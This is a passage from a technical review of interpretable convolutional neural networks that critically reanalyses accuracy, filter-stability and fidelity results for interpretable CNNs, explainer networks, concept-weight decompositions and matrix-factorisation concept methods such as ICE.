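Zhang and colleagues also measured purity, the share of a filter's total activation before masking that falls inside the mask's positive area. In VGG-16, the loss raised average purity from 0.370 to 0.566. The increase confirms that the loss works as intended, but it is weak evidence of interpretability because the loss trains the maps to fit the same templates that define purity.

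The filter loss also made the filters more selective for one category. In a VGG-16 trained on several categories with the standard softmax loss, adding the filter loss raised the average peak activation on a filter's own category from 67.0 to 106.7 and lowered it on the others from 6.0 to 5.1. Although the filter loss makes filters more concentrated and selective, most of the top layer's steadiness comes from the mask.

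### Accuracy up on one task and down on another

The next table gives the original study's accuracies in per cent, with the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second. The first column is for identifying which of six animals a photograph shows, and the others are for distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else.

| Network | Six animals (VOC Part) | One animal (VOC Part) | One animal (ILSVRC) | Birds (CUB200) |
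|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | not reported | 95.40 → 93.93 | 96.28 → 95.38 | 95.59 → 95.35 |
| VGG-M | 81.93 → 88.03 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 97.34 → 95.77 | 97.34 → 96.03 |
| VGG-S | 78.15 → 86.13 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 97.62 → 95.64 | 97.24 → 95.82 |
| VGG-16 | 89.71 → 91.60 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 98.58 → 96.67 | 98.91 → 96.51 |

All twelve single-category accuracies fell. The largest drop was 3.27 points, for VGG-16 on VOC Part, where the error rate more than tripled from 1.34% to 4.61%. On six animals, accuracy rose for all three networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made the rest of the learning easier, but they did not test this.

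A simpler explanation for the gain on six animals might be that the interpretable networks are deeper. The original study describes the extra convolutional layer only for the interpretable networks. The longer study gives ordinary networks an extra layer when it compares instability, but not in its table of accuracies.

The ordinary networks may also have been poorly trained. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the multi-category task in which the network outputs a separate yes or no for each animal, and they report the average accuracy. With 30 animals, VGG-M's accuracy was 96.73% with ordinary filters and 97.99% with interpretable ones. But if each photograph shows one animal, a program that always outputs "no" is right 29 times out of 30, or 96.67%. The ordinary VGG-M was hardly better than that, so it is a poor baseline for showing that interpretable filters help.

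The mask is the most likely cause of the drop in single-category accuracy. The longer study reports one single-category accuracy per network for the mask without the filter loss: 93.98% for AlexNet, 93.13% for VGG-M, 93.83% for VGG-S and 97.02% for VGG-16. Each is lower than the ordinary network's accuracy on all three collections. So accuracy drops even without the loss that pushes filters towards a single part, presumably because the mask discards every response except the strongest. The extra layer, which starts from random weights, could also contribute.

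In the longer study, Zhang and colleagues also tested filters individually, using each filter's strongest activation to decide whether an image showed a bird. On average, a VGG-16 filter was right 72.1% of the time in the ordinary network and 82.4% in the interpretable one. Yet the interpretable network as a whole was less accurate at recognising birds, at 96.51% against 98.91% for the ordinary network, so discrimination power can rise in individual filters while falling in the full network.

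Redundancy might explain this. When the researchers named the parts by hand, 75% of the filters in the horse network corresponded to the torso, and 89% of those in the cat network corresponded to the eyes or the nose and mouth. Filters that all detect the torso add little to one another, however good each one is. An ordinary layer with messier filters may cover more of the evidence.

The interpretable networks were also slightly easier to fool with adversarial images, which are photographs altered just enough to change the network's answer. The average alteration needed fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243 for VGG-M, but only from 0.00293 to 0.00280 for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of texture information. The alteration needed fell for all three VGG networks, but by less than the stated spreads of 0.0012 to 0.0015, so this is at most weak evidence that interpretable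 networks are easier to fool.

### More classes and looser constraints

Zhang and colleagues expected accuracy to suffer with many categories, because each filter responds to only one. The modified layers of VGG-16 have 512 filters each, which would allow about 85 per category for six animals but only two or three for 200 bird species. Their largest test had 30 categories, and the CUB200 test only separated birds from other images. They therefore didn't test similar species with different plumage, where one would most expect interpretability to conflict with accuracy. They also concede that the method assumes one object per image and doesn't suit texture.

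Later work on a related constraint supports the worry about many classes. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a gate that lets a filter's activation through only for images of the class or classes assigned to that filter. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the gate with a second route through the network that has to classify each image using only the filters assigned to one class. The first route still uses all the filters and produces the final prediction.

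With 10 classes, this barely reduced accuracy. A ResNet-18 went from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Given only the filters for one class, it still reached 94.8%, against 58.8% for an ordinary network whose filters the researchers assigned to classes at random. With 100 classes, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4%, and with 200 from 61.9% to 55.5%. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but one would expect larger drops with more classes if classes have to stop sharing filters. These filters are also interpretable only in a limited sense, because knowing that a filter responds to cats doesn't tell us which feature of a cat it uses.

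In a 2021 successor to the interpretable CNN, filters can represent regions of any shape. Guo and colleagues also retested this version. It scored 75.4% on the six VOC Part animals, against 78.2% for the ordinary ResNet-18, so it did not repeat the original's multi-category gain on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 it scored 95.5%, slightly better than the ordinary network.

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, argue that masks are too harsh, so they use only penalties. They divide each layer's filters into groups before training. One penalty encourages the filters in a group to respond to the same area of an image, and another keeps each filter's response compact. A third, which they call a block norm, shrinks the weights of whole groups so that a few groups dominate. The concepts that the groups learn need not be object parts.

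They count unique detectors as Bau and colleagues do, and add up the counts over several layers.

| Network and training images | Unique detectors | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 130 → 185 | 51.14 → 50.46 |
| VGG16, scenes | 315 → 332 | 54.91 → 54.91 |
| AlexNet, objects | 136 → 141 | 56.30 → 55.09 |
| VGG16, objects | 259 → 266 | 71.79 → 70.55 |

Varshneya and colleagues write that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case, but their results show losses of 1.21 and 1.24 points for the two object networks. Those networks also gained the fewest detectors. AlexNet on scenes gained 55 detectors and lost 0.68 points, while VGG16 on scenes gained 17 without losing accuracy. If interpretability reduced accuracy at a fixed rate, we would expect networks that gained more detectors to lose more accuracy.

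The block norm alone raised AlexNet's detector count on scenes from 130 to 173, so most of that gain came from favouring a few groups of filters rather than from controlling where they respond. The comparison is also flawed because the baselines were ready-made networks from public collections, and differences in training could easily shift accuracy by half a point or more in either direction.

The same problem affects a more recent design, from Farvardin and Chapman's *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026). In the larger tests, the network assigns about six of its final feature maps to each class and averages them to get the class score, with no learned weights. It also limits how much each layer can change the features, so that a map keeps roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reached 81.78% accuracy,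 compared with 76.98% for a plain version of the same network and 83.44% for the best ResNet.

That looks like a small loss of accuracy relative to the best model, but the best ResNet also had a stronger training procedure. ResNet-18 reached only 77.74% under the simpler procedure that Farvardin and Chapman used for their own network. They did not report results for their design under the stronger procedure, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the constraints. Their evaluation tests whether the maps highlight pixels that matter for a class, not whether a filter matches a part or any other concept.

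*DUNE* (2026) works on networks that have already been trained. It splits the weights of a mixed unit into several subunits, one per concept. Their outputs add up exactly to the unit's original value before the network sets negative values to zero, so the network can add them back together without changing its accuracy. If these subunits are as clear as filters trained to respond to one part, there is little reason to accept the accuracy losses that came with the mask.

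## Attaching an explainer network to an unchanged classifier

A year after the interpretable CNN, Zhang and colleagues tried to get filters that clearly represent object parts without losing accuracy. They left the classifier, which they call the performer, unchanged and trained a second network, the explainer, to translate the performer's features into object parts. The performer therefore keeps its accuracy, but the translation can lose information. In eight of the eleven comparisons they report, the performer made between 1.8 and 5.5 times as many errors with the translated features as with its own.

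### Two routes to a prediction

The explainer takes its input from the performer's second-to-last convolutional layer. After that layer, the performer has one more convolutional layer and then several fully connected layers, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. The explainer runs alongside these layers and produces its own version of the second fully connected layer's output. The performer's final layer can then compute class scores from either version.

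The performer consists of the layers up to the branching point (*E*), the layers that the explainer bypasses (*U*), and the final layer (*C*). Its prediction for an image *I* is *C*(*U*(*E*(*I*))). Replacing *U* with an explainer *X* gives the prediction *C*(*X*(*E*(*I*))). Training adjusts only the weights in *X*, which the performer does not use, so the performer's accuracy cannot change. In their shortened 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues describe this as "physically protecting the CNN's discrimination power".

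As with any post-hoc explanation, leaving the classifier unchanged protects its accuracy but doesn't show that the explainer is good. Substitution accuracy tests that, and is measured by sending images through the explainer and counting the errors.

Later designs have the same gap between the two routes. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) trains a predictor together with an interpreter that reads some of the predictor's hidden layers. It acknowledges that the interpreter cannot be guaranteed to be completely faithful to the predictor, because the last parts of the two networks differ. It suggests letting the interpreter make the final decisions, but users then get the interpreter's accuracy instead of the predictor's.

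### Object parts and a remainder

The explainer splits the performer's features between two tracks. The interpretable track has two convolutional layers with the filter loss and masks of the interpretable CNN, so each filter should respond to one part of one kind of object. The ordinary track has a convolutional layer without that loss or those masks. Zhang and colleagues included it to capture textures and whatever else the part filters miss, because object parts alone were not enough to reconstruct the performer's features.

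The explainer then mixes the two tracks:

mixture = *p* × interpretable track + (1 − *p*) × ordinary track

The explainer learns the weight *p*, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. Zhang and colleagues first divide each feature map by its channel's average total activation so that *p* accurately reflects how much the interpretable track contributes. Suppose a channel's activations add up to 200 on average in the interpretable track and 50 in the ordinary one. An image with totals of 300 and 25 then has normalized totals of 1.5 and 0.5. If *p* is 0.8, the mixture has a total of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, of which 1.2 comes from the interpretable track.

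A decoder with two fully connected layers uses the mixture to imitate the performer's first two fully connected layers. The decoder starts with weights copied from those layers, and the first layer of the interpretable track starts with weights copied from the performer's top convolutional layer. The explainer's other two convolutional layers start with random weights.

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

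Loss = Σ λ‖*d* − *u*‖² − η log *p* + Σ μ × filter loss

The first sum runs over the decoder's two layers, where *d* is the decoder's output and *u* is the performer's. The last sum runs over the interpretable filters. λ, η and μ weight the terms. Training uses no class or part labels.

The middle term pushes *p* upwards. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers −log *p* from 0.69 to 0.11, and η multiplies this reduction by a million for AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S, or by 150,000 for VGG-16. The reconstruction term usually pulls *p* towards a more moderate value, since the ordinary track helps to match the performer's features. In the second interpretable layer, Zhang and colleagues apply the filter loss to the mixture of the two tracks, which also pushes *p* upwards.

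### Steadier filters, more errors

Zhang and colleagues trained explainers for 28 performers that each distinguished one kind of animal from other images. These performers covered four network designs and seven categories: six animals from Pascal-Part (called VOC Part above) and birds from CUB200, whose 200 species the team treated as one category. The team also trained explainers for three performers that each recognised all six Pascal-Part animals.

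To measure interpretability, they compared the location instability of the second interpretable layer with that of the performer's top convolutional layer. The table shows this comparison alongside the performer's errors when it uses its own features and when it uses the explainer's. The figures for one animal are averages over the six Pascal-Part categories.

| Task | Network | Location instability | Change | Error (%) | Increase in points |
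|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | VGG-M | 0.135 → 0.097 | −28% | 6.12 → 6.62 | 0.50 |
| | VGG-S | 0.138 → 0.107 | −22% | 5.95 → 6.97 | 1.02 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.128 → 0.109 | −15% | 2.03 → 2.17 | 0.14 |
| One animal | AlexNet | 0.140 → 0.096 | −31% | 4.60 → 8.20 | 3.60 |
| | VGG-M | 0.141 → 0.097 | −31% | 3.18 → 8.58 | 5.40 |
| | VGG-S | 0.139 → 0.094 | −32% | 2.26 → 10.97 | 8.71 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.139 → 0.090 | −35% | 1.34 → 6.12 | 4.78 |
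| Birds | AlexNet | 0.150 → 0.091 | −40% | 4.41 → 10.98 | 6.57 |
| | VGG-M | 0.148 → 0.082 | −45% | 2.66 → 6.84 | 4.18 |
| | VGG-S | 0.148 → 0.070 | −52% | 2.76 → 8.53 | 5.77 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.137 → 0.049 | −64% | 1.09 → 6.04 | 4.95 |

The filters became steadier in every case. The layer that feeds the explainer was about as unstable as the performer's top layer, so the steadiness did not simply come from the explainer's input.

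In the main text, Zhang and colleagues give substitution errors only for the six-animal runs, where the increases are small, and put the other eight pairs in an appendix. They also report there that the explainers had only 35.7% to 68.8% of the performers' instability. That range fits the one-animal and bird runs but not the six-animal runs, where the figure was 72% to 85%. The main text therefore presents the largest gains in interpretability alongside the smallest losses of accuracy, although they come from different experiments. The 2019 version repeats the instability results and gives no substitution errors.

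The results look like a trade-off between stability and accuracy. With six animals, instability fell by 15% to 28% and errors rose by at most about one point. On the other tasks, instability fell by 31% to 64% and errors rose by 3.6 to 8.7 points.

This pattern comes almost entirely from the contrast between the six-animal task and the rest. Instability fell much further on birds than on the single Pascal-Part animals, but the average increase in errors was about the same, at 5.4 points against 5.6. Within the bird runs, AlexNet had the smallest fall in instability but the largest increase in errors, whereas a trade-off would give it the smallest increase. The ratio of the explainers' errors to the performers' on birds does fit a trade-off, rising from 2.5 to 2.6, 3.1 and 5.5 as the fall in instability grew. But VGG-16 started with by far the fewest errors, so even an average increase would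 have given it the highest ratio.

### Why the tasks are hard to compare

The increases on six animals are small partly because of how Zhang and colleagues counted errors. The performers' error rates match, to two decimal places, the accuracies they reported for ordinary networks in the longer interpretable-CNN study, so these are almost certainly the same networks. On six animals, the matching version gives a separate yes or no for each animal, and its accuracy is averaged over those answers. VGG-M gets 93.88% of them right, which gives the error of 6.12%.

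Each photograph therefore has six answers, most of them an easy "no". VGG-S's increase of 1.02 points means about six extra wrong answers per 100 photographs, compared with nearly nine for the one-animal VGG-S. Averaged over the three VGG networks, the increase is 3.3 wrong answers per 100 photographs with six animals and 6.3 with one. Counted this way, the increase with six animals is about half the increase with one, whereas the published percentages make it look like less than a tenth.

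Other differences between the tasks could affect the results. The instability scores for birds use the head, back and tail as landmarks, while those for the other animals use the head, neck and torso. In the one-animal and bird runs, Zhang and colleagues estimated the usual activations for the normalisation step only from images that contained the animal. That might distort the explainer's features on images without the animal and add errors unrelated to object parts.

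A yes-or-no classifier is also sensitive to small shifts in its score. If the explainer lowered every score by the same amount, the performer would reject some animals it previously accepted, even though the features still ranked the images in the same order. Choosing a new threshold would correct these errors without making the features less interpretable, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

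The table is only suggestive. A better test would train several explainers for the same performer, each with a different weight on the filter loss, and plot instability against substitution error.

The gap in errors doesn't measure fidelity either, although *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) reports that work on stand-in models mainly judges fidelity this way. For a yes-or-no task, the two error rates do put limits on fidelity, because two classifiers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. On birds, VGG-16 is wrong on 1.09% of images with its own features and on 6.04% with the explainer's. The predictions must therefore differ on between 4.95% and 7.13% of images, so fidelity is between 93% and 95%. For VGG-S on one animal, it is between 87% and 91%. These figures are fairly high, but the explanation is least reliable on images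 that are difficult for the performer or that it gets wrong, and these may be the ones people most want explained.

### Imitation against training on labels

Both studies apparently used the same ordinary networks, so we can compare the explainer with the interpretable CNN, which it was meant to improve on. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over the networks tested on each task. The last column is for a variant of the explainer that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the correct class, using a classification loss instead of the reconstruction loss.

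| Task | Performer | Interpretable CNN | Explainer | Explainer trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | 4.7 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| One animal | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Birds | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.4 |

The explainer's features led to more errors than the interpretable CNN in all eleven comparisons. Someone who wanted a classifier whose decisions pass through part filters would have done better to train one from the start. The explainer has a harder task because it is trained to imitate another network without class labels, while the interpretable CNN can also adjust its earlier layers. Still, on these figures, post-hoc explanation moved the loss of accuracy from the classifier to the explainer's features and made it larger.

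The explainer variant trained on labels had fewer errors than the performer in seven of the eleven comparisons, including all four on birds. It also had fewer errors than the ordinary explainer in every comparison except VGG-16 on six animals. An explainer with masks, filter losses and a mixing weight therefore has enough capacity to classify about as well as the performer. Most of the ordinary explainer's extra errors must come from imperfect imitation rather than from a lack of information in part features.

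But this variant doesn't show that part features are sufficient, either. It still has the ordinary track, and Zhang and colleagues report neither its mixing weight nor its location instability. Its accuracy could have improved because it relied more on unconstrained features, or because its part filters shifted towards whatever separates the classes.

An explainer trained on labels no longer explains the performer, as Zhang and colleagues accept. Suppose the performer recognises horses partly by the grass around them, and so mistakes a cow in a meadow for a horse. A good explainer should reproduce that mistake. Training on labels penalises the explainer for it, so the explainer would learn to rely on the animal's features instead, becoming more accurate but less faithful to the performer.

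### Is 96% of the information about parts?

Zhang and colleagues use *p* to measure how much of the performer can be explained as object parts. In 2018, they wrote that about 80% to 96% of "activation scores" in VGG networks came from interpretable features. By 2019, they were describing information rather than activation scores. For a VGG-16 trained on birds, where *p* was 0.9579, they wrote that about 96% of the performer's feature information could be represented as object parts and about 4% came from textures and noise.

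The number doesn't support that, because it is the interpretable track's share of the explainer's own mixture after normalisation. Anything in the performer that neither track captured is missing from both shares. The same VGG-16 made 5.5 times as many errors when it used the explainer's features, which included the ordinary track's contribution, so both tracks missed something useful.

A large share of the activation can also carry very little information. Suppose *p* is 0.9, and the interpretable track has a normalised total of 1.0 for every image. It adds 0.9 to the mixture whether or not the image shows a bird. The ordinary track has a total of 0.2 for birds and 1.8 for everything else, so it adds 0.02 or 0.18. The mixture's total is 0.92 for birds and 1.08 for other images, and the entire difference comes from the ordinary track, which supplies a tenth of the activation. This is an extreme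 case, since real feature maps also vary in where they are active, but *p* alone can't rule it out.

A high *p* is even less surprising because the training loss directly rewards it. Interpreting the value would require knowing how much *p* and the substitution error change when η is reduced. A simpler test would be to set the ordinary track to zero in a trained explainer and count the errors. The published substitution errors were all measured with both tracks, so they probably understate the accuracy lost by using object parts alone.

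There is also a mistake in the main table of *p* values. Its columns for one animal and for six animals appear to have been swapped. The main table has an entry for AlexNet under six animals, but Zhang and colleagues did not train an AlexNet on that task, and the appendix shows the same value as the average of six one-animal runs. The 2019 version repeats the error. These are the values according to the appendix:

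| Network | One animal | Six animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.71 | not tested | 0.58 |
| VGG-M | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VGG-S | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| VGG-16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The swap changes little for VGG-16, whose two values are nearly equal, but it matters for VGG-M. VGG-M's explainer relied more on the ordinary track when recognising one animal than when recognising six, the reverse of what the main table shows. The conclusion of the 2019 version gives a figure of "about 90% of signals", which is a poor summary of the whole set because AlexNet's value on birds is 0.58.

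### Missing comparisons

The explainer's training may contribute little to its filters' greater stability. On the same one-animal task, interpretable CNNs with masks but no filter loss had an instability of 0.089 to 0.094, about the same as the explainers' 0.090 to 0.097. Zhang and colleagues don't include the obvious control, an explainer with masks but no filter loss. Extra depth could also matter, since the interpretable track has one more convolutional layer than the part of the performer it replaces. On birds, though, depth is unlikely to be the whole reason, because adding an ordinary layer lowered VGG-16's instability only to 0.097, while the explainer reached 0.049.

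The experiment also lacks an explainer with only the ordinary track. If that explainer raised errors by five points too, the loss would come from imitating the performer's upper layers, whatever the filters stood for. If it raised them by one point, most of the loss could fairly be attributed to using part features. The experiment's main question depends on which case is true, and the published errors are not enough to tell.

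Recent work on sparse autoencoders shows why such controls matter. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders on language models with versions in which important parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and reproduced 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%.

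Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features occurred much more often than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the features the network uses.

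These results come from text, and explainers differ from sparse autoencoders in many ways, so the results don't show that the explainer's part filters are arbitrary. But the explainer starts with copied weights and its masks steady its filters automatically, so a version with random, frozen part filters could plausibly do quite well on both measures. Image researchers have begun to include such baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports results for randomly activated and untrained autoencoders alongside trained ones, though on newer image models that are not convolutional networks.

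Zhang and colleagues did not ask people whether the explainer's features were easier to understand, either. The feature maps they selected to show do look cleaner than the performer's. In one bird explainer, they assigned 58 filters to the head, 167 to the neck and 243 to the torso, so they can report how much each part contributed to a prediction. A user might find that helpful, but the 243 torso filters could differ in ways that affect the performer's predictions, and a shared label would hide those differences.

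As in the interpretable CNN study, Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks, which were already standard in 2018. They base their claim of broad applicability on four older designs.

### Splitting a class score into contributions

Later in 2018, a group that also included Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the explainer study, proposed an explainer that doesn't rebuild feature maps. Chen and colleagues express a class score as a sum of contributions from named concepts:

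score ≈ α₁*y*₁ + α₂*y*₂ + … + α*ₙyₙ* + *b*

Here *y*₁ is how strongly a detector finds concept 1 in the image, and α₁ is that concept's weight. A 152-layer network computes new weights for every image, so the head might count more when a bird is standing and the wing more when it is flying. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the performer's score.

Because the weights change, the explainer can easily match the performer's score with a wrong explanation. Suppose the performer's score is 3.9, the head has a strength of 2, the torso has a strength of 1, and *b* is 0. Weights of 1.5 and 0.9 give contributions of 3.0 from the head and 0.9 from the torso. Weights of 0.2 and 3.5 give 0.4 and 3.5. Both sums equal 3.9, but most of the score comes from the head in the first case and from the torso in the second.

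The explainer tended to rely on a few concepts and ignore most of the others. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues estimate how sensitive the performer's score is to each concept and push the weights towards those estimates early in training. They check the contributions by deleting all the performer's filters for one part of a dog, such as the eyes, and recording how much its score falls. In the 2019 version of their paper, guiding the weights with the estimates reduced the average error in the contributions from 0.164 to 0.100 of the average score, or to 0.089 with a stronger setting.

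This improvement barely showed in the accuracy figures. For VGG-16, the explainer classified 96.7% of images correctly without guidance and 95.6% with it. For the other three networks, guidance raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Substitution accuracy can show that an explanation has lost information, but on this evidence it is a poor way to choose between two explanations that have lost about the same amount.

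The guided explainers' accuracies for recognising one animal were close to the performers':

| Network | Performer (%) | Explainer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| VGG-M | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| VGG-S | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| VGG-16 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The performers here are interpretable CNNs, with accuracies matching those in the 2017 study, so this result is less of an improvement on the earlier explainer's than it first appears. An ordinary VGG-16 reached 98.7% on this task, so the interpretable network had already lost over three percentage points before an explainer was attached. Chen and colleagues also chose the explainer's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy, because it had never been trained on class labels. This removes errors caused by a uniform shift in scores, but may slightly overstate the explainer's accuracy.

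Their second experiment used an ordinary VGG-16 trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. The explainer had to account for one attribute, such as "young", using the other 39 as concepts. Averaged over four target attributes, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.9% in the 2018 version and to 87.4% in the published version, which gave the guidance a far larger weight. In the published version, the loss ranged from 0.9 points for "male" to 4.7 for "attractive", which makes sense if the listed attributes cover some judgements better than others.

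Even these accuracies may overstate how much the concepts explain. The network that sets the weights receives the performer's features directly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a black box. It could in principle infer the class from those features and choose weights that produce the right total, using the concepts only as numbers to multiply. Using the same weights for all images would prevent this, but the explainer could then no longer weight concepts differently for standing and flying birds.

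## Factoring feature maps into concepts and classifying from the reconstruction

Training a second network to translate features into object parts led to far more errors than the classifier made with its own features. In 2020 a different team, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, introduced Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), which instead uses matrix factorisation, a standard way to summarise a large table of numbers with a few patterns. Multiplying the factors gives an approximation of the original features, so the loss of accuracy is easy to measure. The team also tested how well 157 people recognised the concepts.

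### Concept scores times concept directions

ICE works on the last feature maps before the network averages them. In a ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of these maps, so every position has a list of 2,048 activations that describes one patch of the photograph. ICE stacks the lists from all positions in all training images of one class into a matrix *V*, with one row per patch. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to *V*:

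*V* = *SP* + *U*

Each row of *P* is a concept direction, a pattern of activations across the channels. Each row of *S* holds one patch's scores for the concepts, and *U* is the residual, the part of the activations that the concepts don't capture. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the sum of the squared entries of *U* while keeping every entry of *S* and *P* at zero or above. Each patch is therefore approximated by adding concepts together, for example part wheel and part feather, and never by subtracting one from another.

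A small example has three patches and three channels, which respond to rims, spokes and feathers. The patches are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and we want two concepts. A first guess at the concept directions might be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The third patch is exactly three times the second direction. We score the other two patches on the first direction by multiplying each patch by the direction entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by the direction's sum of squares, which is 5. This shortcut works because the two directions share no channels. The scores are (4 + 1)/5 = 1 and (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. The first patch is reconstructed exactly, but the second becomes (1.6, 0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.80.

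Next, we keep the scores fixed and update the direction. The best rim entry is (1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1)/(1² + 0.8²) = 1.71, and the best spoke entry is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2)/(1² + 0.8²) = 1.59. This reduces the squared error to 1.10. As we repeat the two steps, the rim and spoke entries converge to the same value, so we can scale the final direction to (1, 1, 0).

| Patch | Wheel score | Feather score | Rebuilt patch | Residual |
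|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

The squared error is now 1, and the squared activations originally summed to 19, so the two concepts keep about 95% of that sum. No other pair of directions does better, even with negative numbers allowed.

That small residual can still have a large effect on classification. Suppose the class "car" weights rims by 2 and spokes by 1, "bicycle" does the reverse, and both give feathers zero weight. An image of patches like the first scores 5 for car and 4 for bicycle. After the factorisation, both scores are 4.5. The concept "wheel" is easy to understand, but it does not distinguish the two classes.

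ICE can trace such losses exactly because the network's last steps, averaging and a weighted sum, are linear. If *W* holds a class's weights, the score splits into three parts:

class score = average(*S*) × *PW* + average(*U*) × *W* + *b*

The product *PW* gives each concept a weight that is the same for every image. In the example, "wheel" has a weight of 3 for both classes and contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to each. The residual adds 0.5 for car and subtracts 0.5 for bicycle. In earlier layers, or in networks with several layers after the feature maps, a concept's effect can change from image to image, so ICE can only estimate an average weight.

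### Most of the loss comes from compression

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that all three are the same factorisation under different constraints. K-means assigns each patch to exactly one concept, while PCA requires perpendicular directions but allows negative entries. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this view to later methods.

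Such experiments need a control that compresses the feature maps by the same amount but whose components need not be interpretable. PCA can serve as this control, and it gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of components.

The test used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (76.2% accuracy) and the other on the 200 bird species of CUB (84.2%). Zhang, Madumal and colleagues made a separate factorisation for every class, with 5 to 50 concepts in steps of 5, and measured fidelity by label and by class score.

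PCA did best on both measures, NMF came close behind, and k-means did worst. As the number of concepts grew, fidelity improved and PCA's lead over NMF widened. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt features lowered accuracy by 2–5% for both NMF and PCA. Since the control lost about as much as NMF, most of the loss seems to come from reducing 2,048 channels to a few dozen components, not from making those components interpretable.

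Fel, Boutin and colleagues quantified a similar gap by factoring features from ten ImageNet classes in three networks and measuring the reconstruction error relative to the size of the features.

| Network | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, but all the errors are large. If features can change this much while accuracy falls by only a few points, much of what the factorisation discards must have little effect on classification.

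The 2–5% figure is probably too low for a classifier that must choose among all 1,000 classes, because the label test by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues considered only the top five, which is a much easier choice. PCA is also an imperfect control. It first subtracts the average feature pattern, which is in effect an extra component, and it preserves features rather than predictions. A compression trained to preserve predictions might lose much less. In the extreme case, a single direction, given by the classifier's own weights for a class, is enough to reproduce that class's score exactly.

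### The best reconstruction is the hardest to recognise

For the human study, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned 157 people to nine groups, one for each combination of the three factorisations with three networks (the two ResNet-50s and an Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet), so each person saw only one method.

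Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate explanations from the same class matched it. Five example images illustrated each candidate. After five practice images, participants answered 15 test questions. They also described each candidate in one or two words and rated their confidence and satisfaction. To compare descriptions, the researchers used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. A similarity near 1 means that people chose nearly the same words.

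| Network and images | Method | Correct matches (%) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4 | 0.59 | 77.7 |
| | K-means | 66.3 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| | PCA | 37.8 | 0.52 | 78.3 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6 | 0.57 | 69.3 |
| | K-means | 44.8 | 0.53 | 75.1 |
| | PCA | 40.0 | 0.49 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | NMF | 81.1 | 0.70 | 79.5 |
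| | K-means | 78.6 | 0.70 | 75.0 |
| | PCA | 57.0 | 0.59 | 61.1 |

PCA had the highest fidelity, but people understood its components least. Participants matched them correctly only 38–57% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They did better with NMF than with PCA on all three networks (*p* < 0.001 for each), but NMF's lead over k-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues also conclude that k-means concepts are more interpretable than PCA's, which holds for the two ResNets but not for Inception-V3 (*p* = 0.754).

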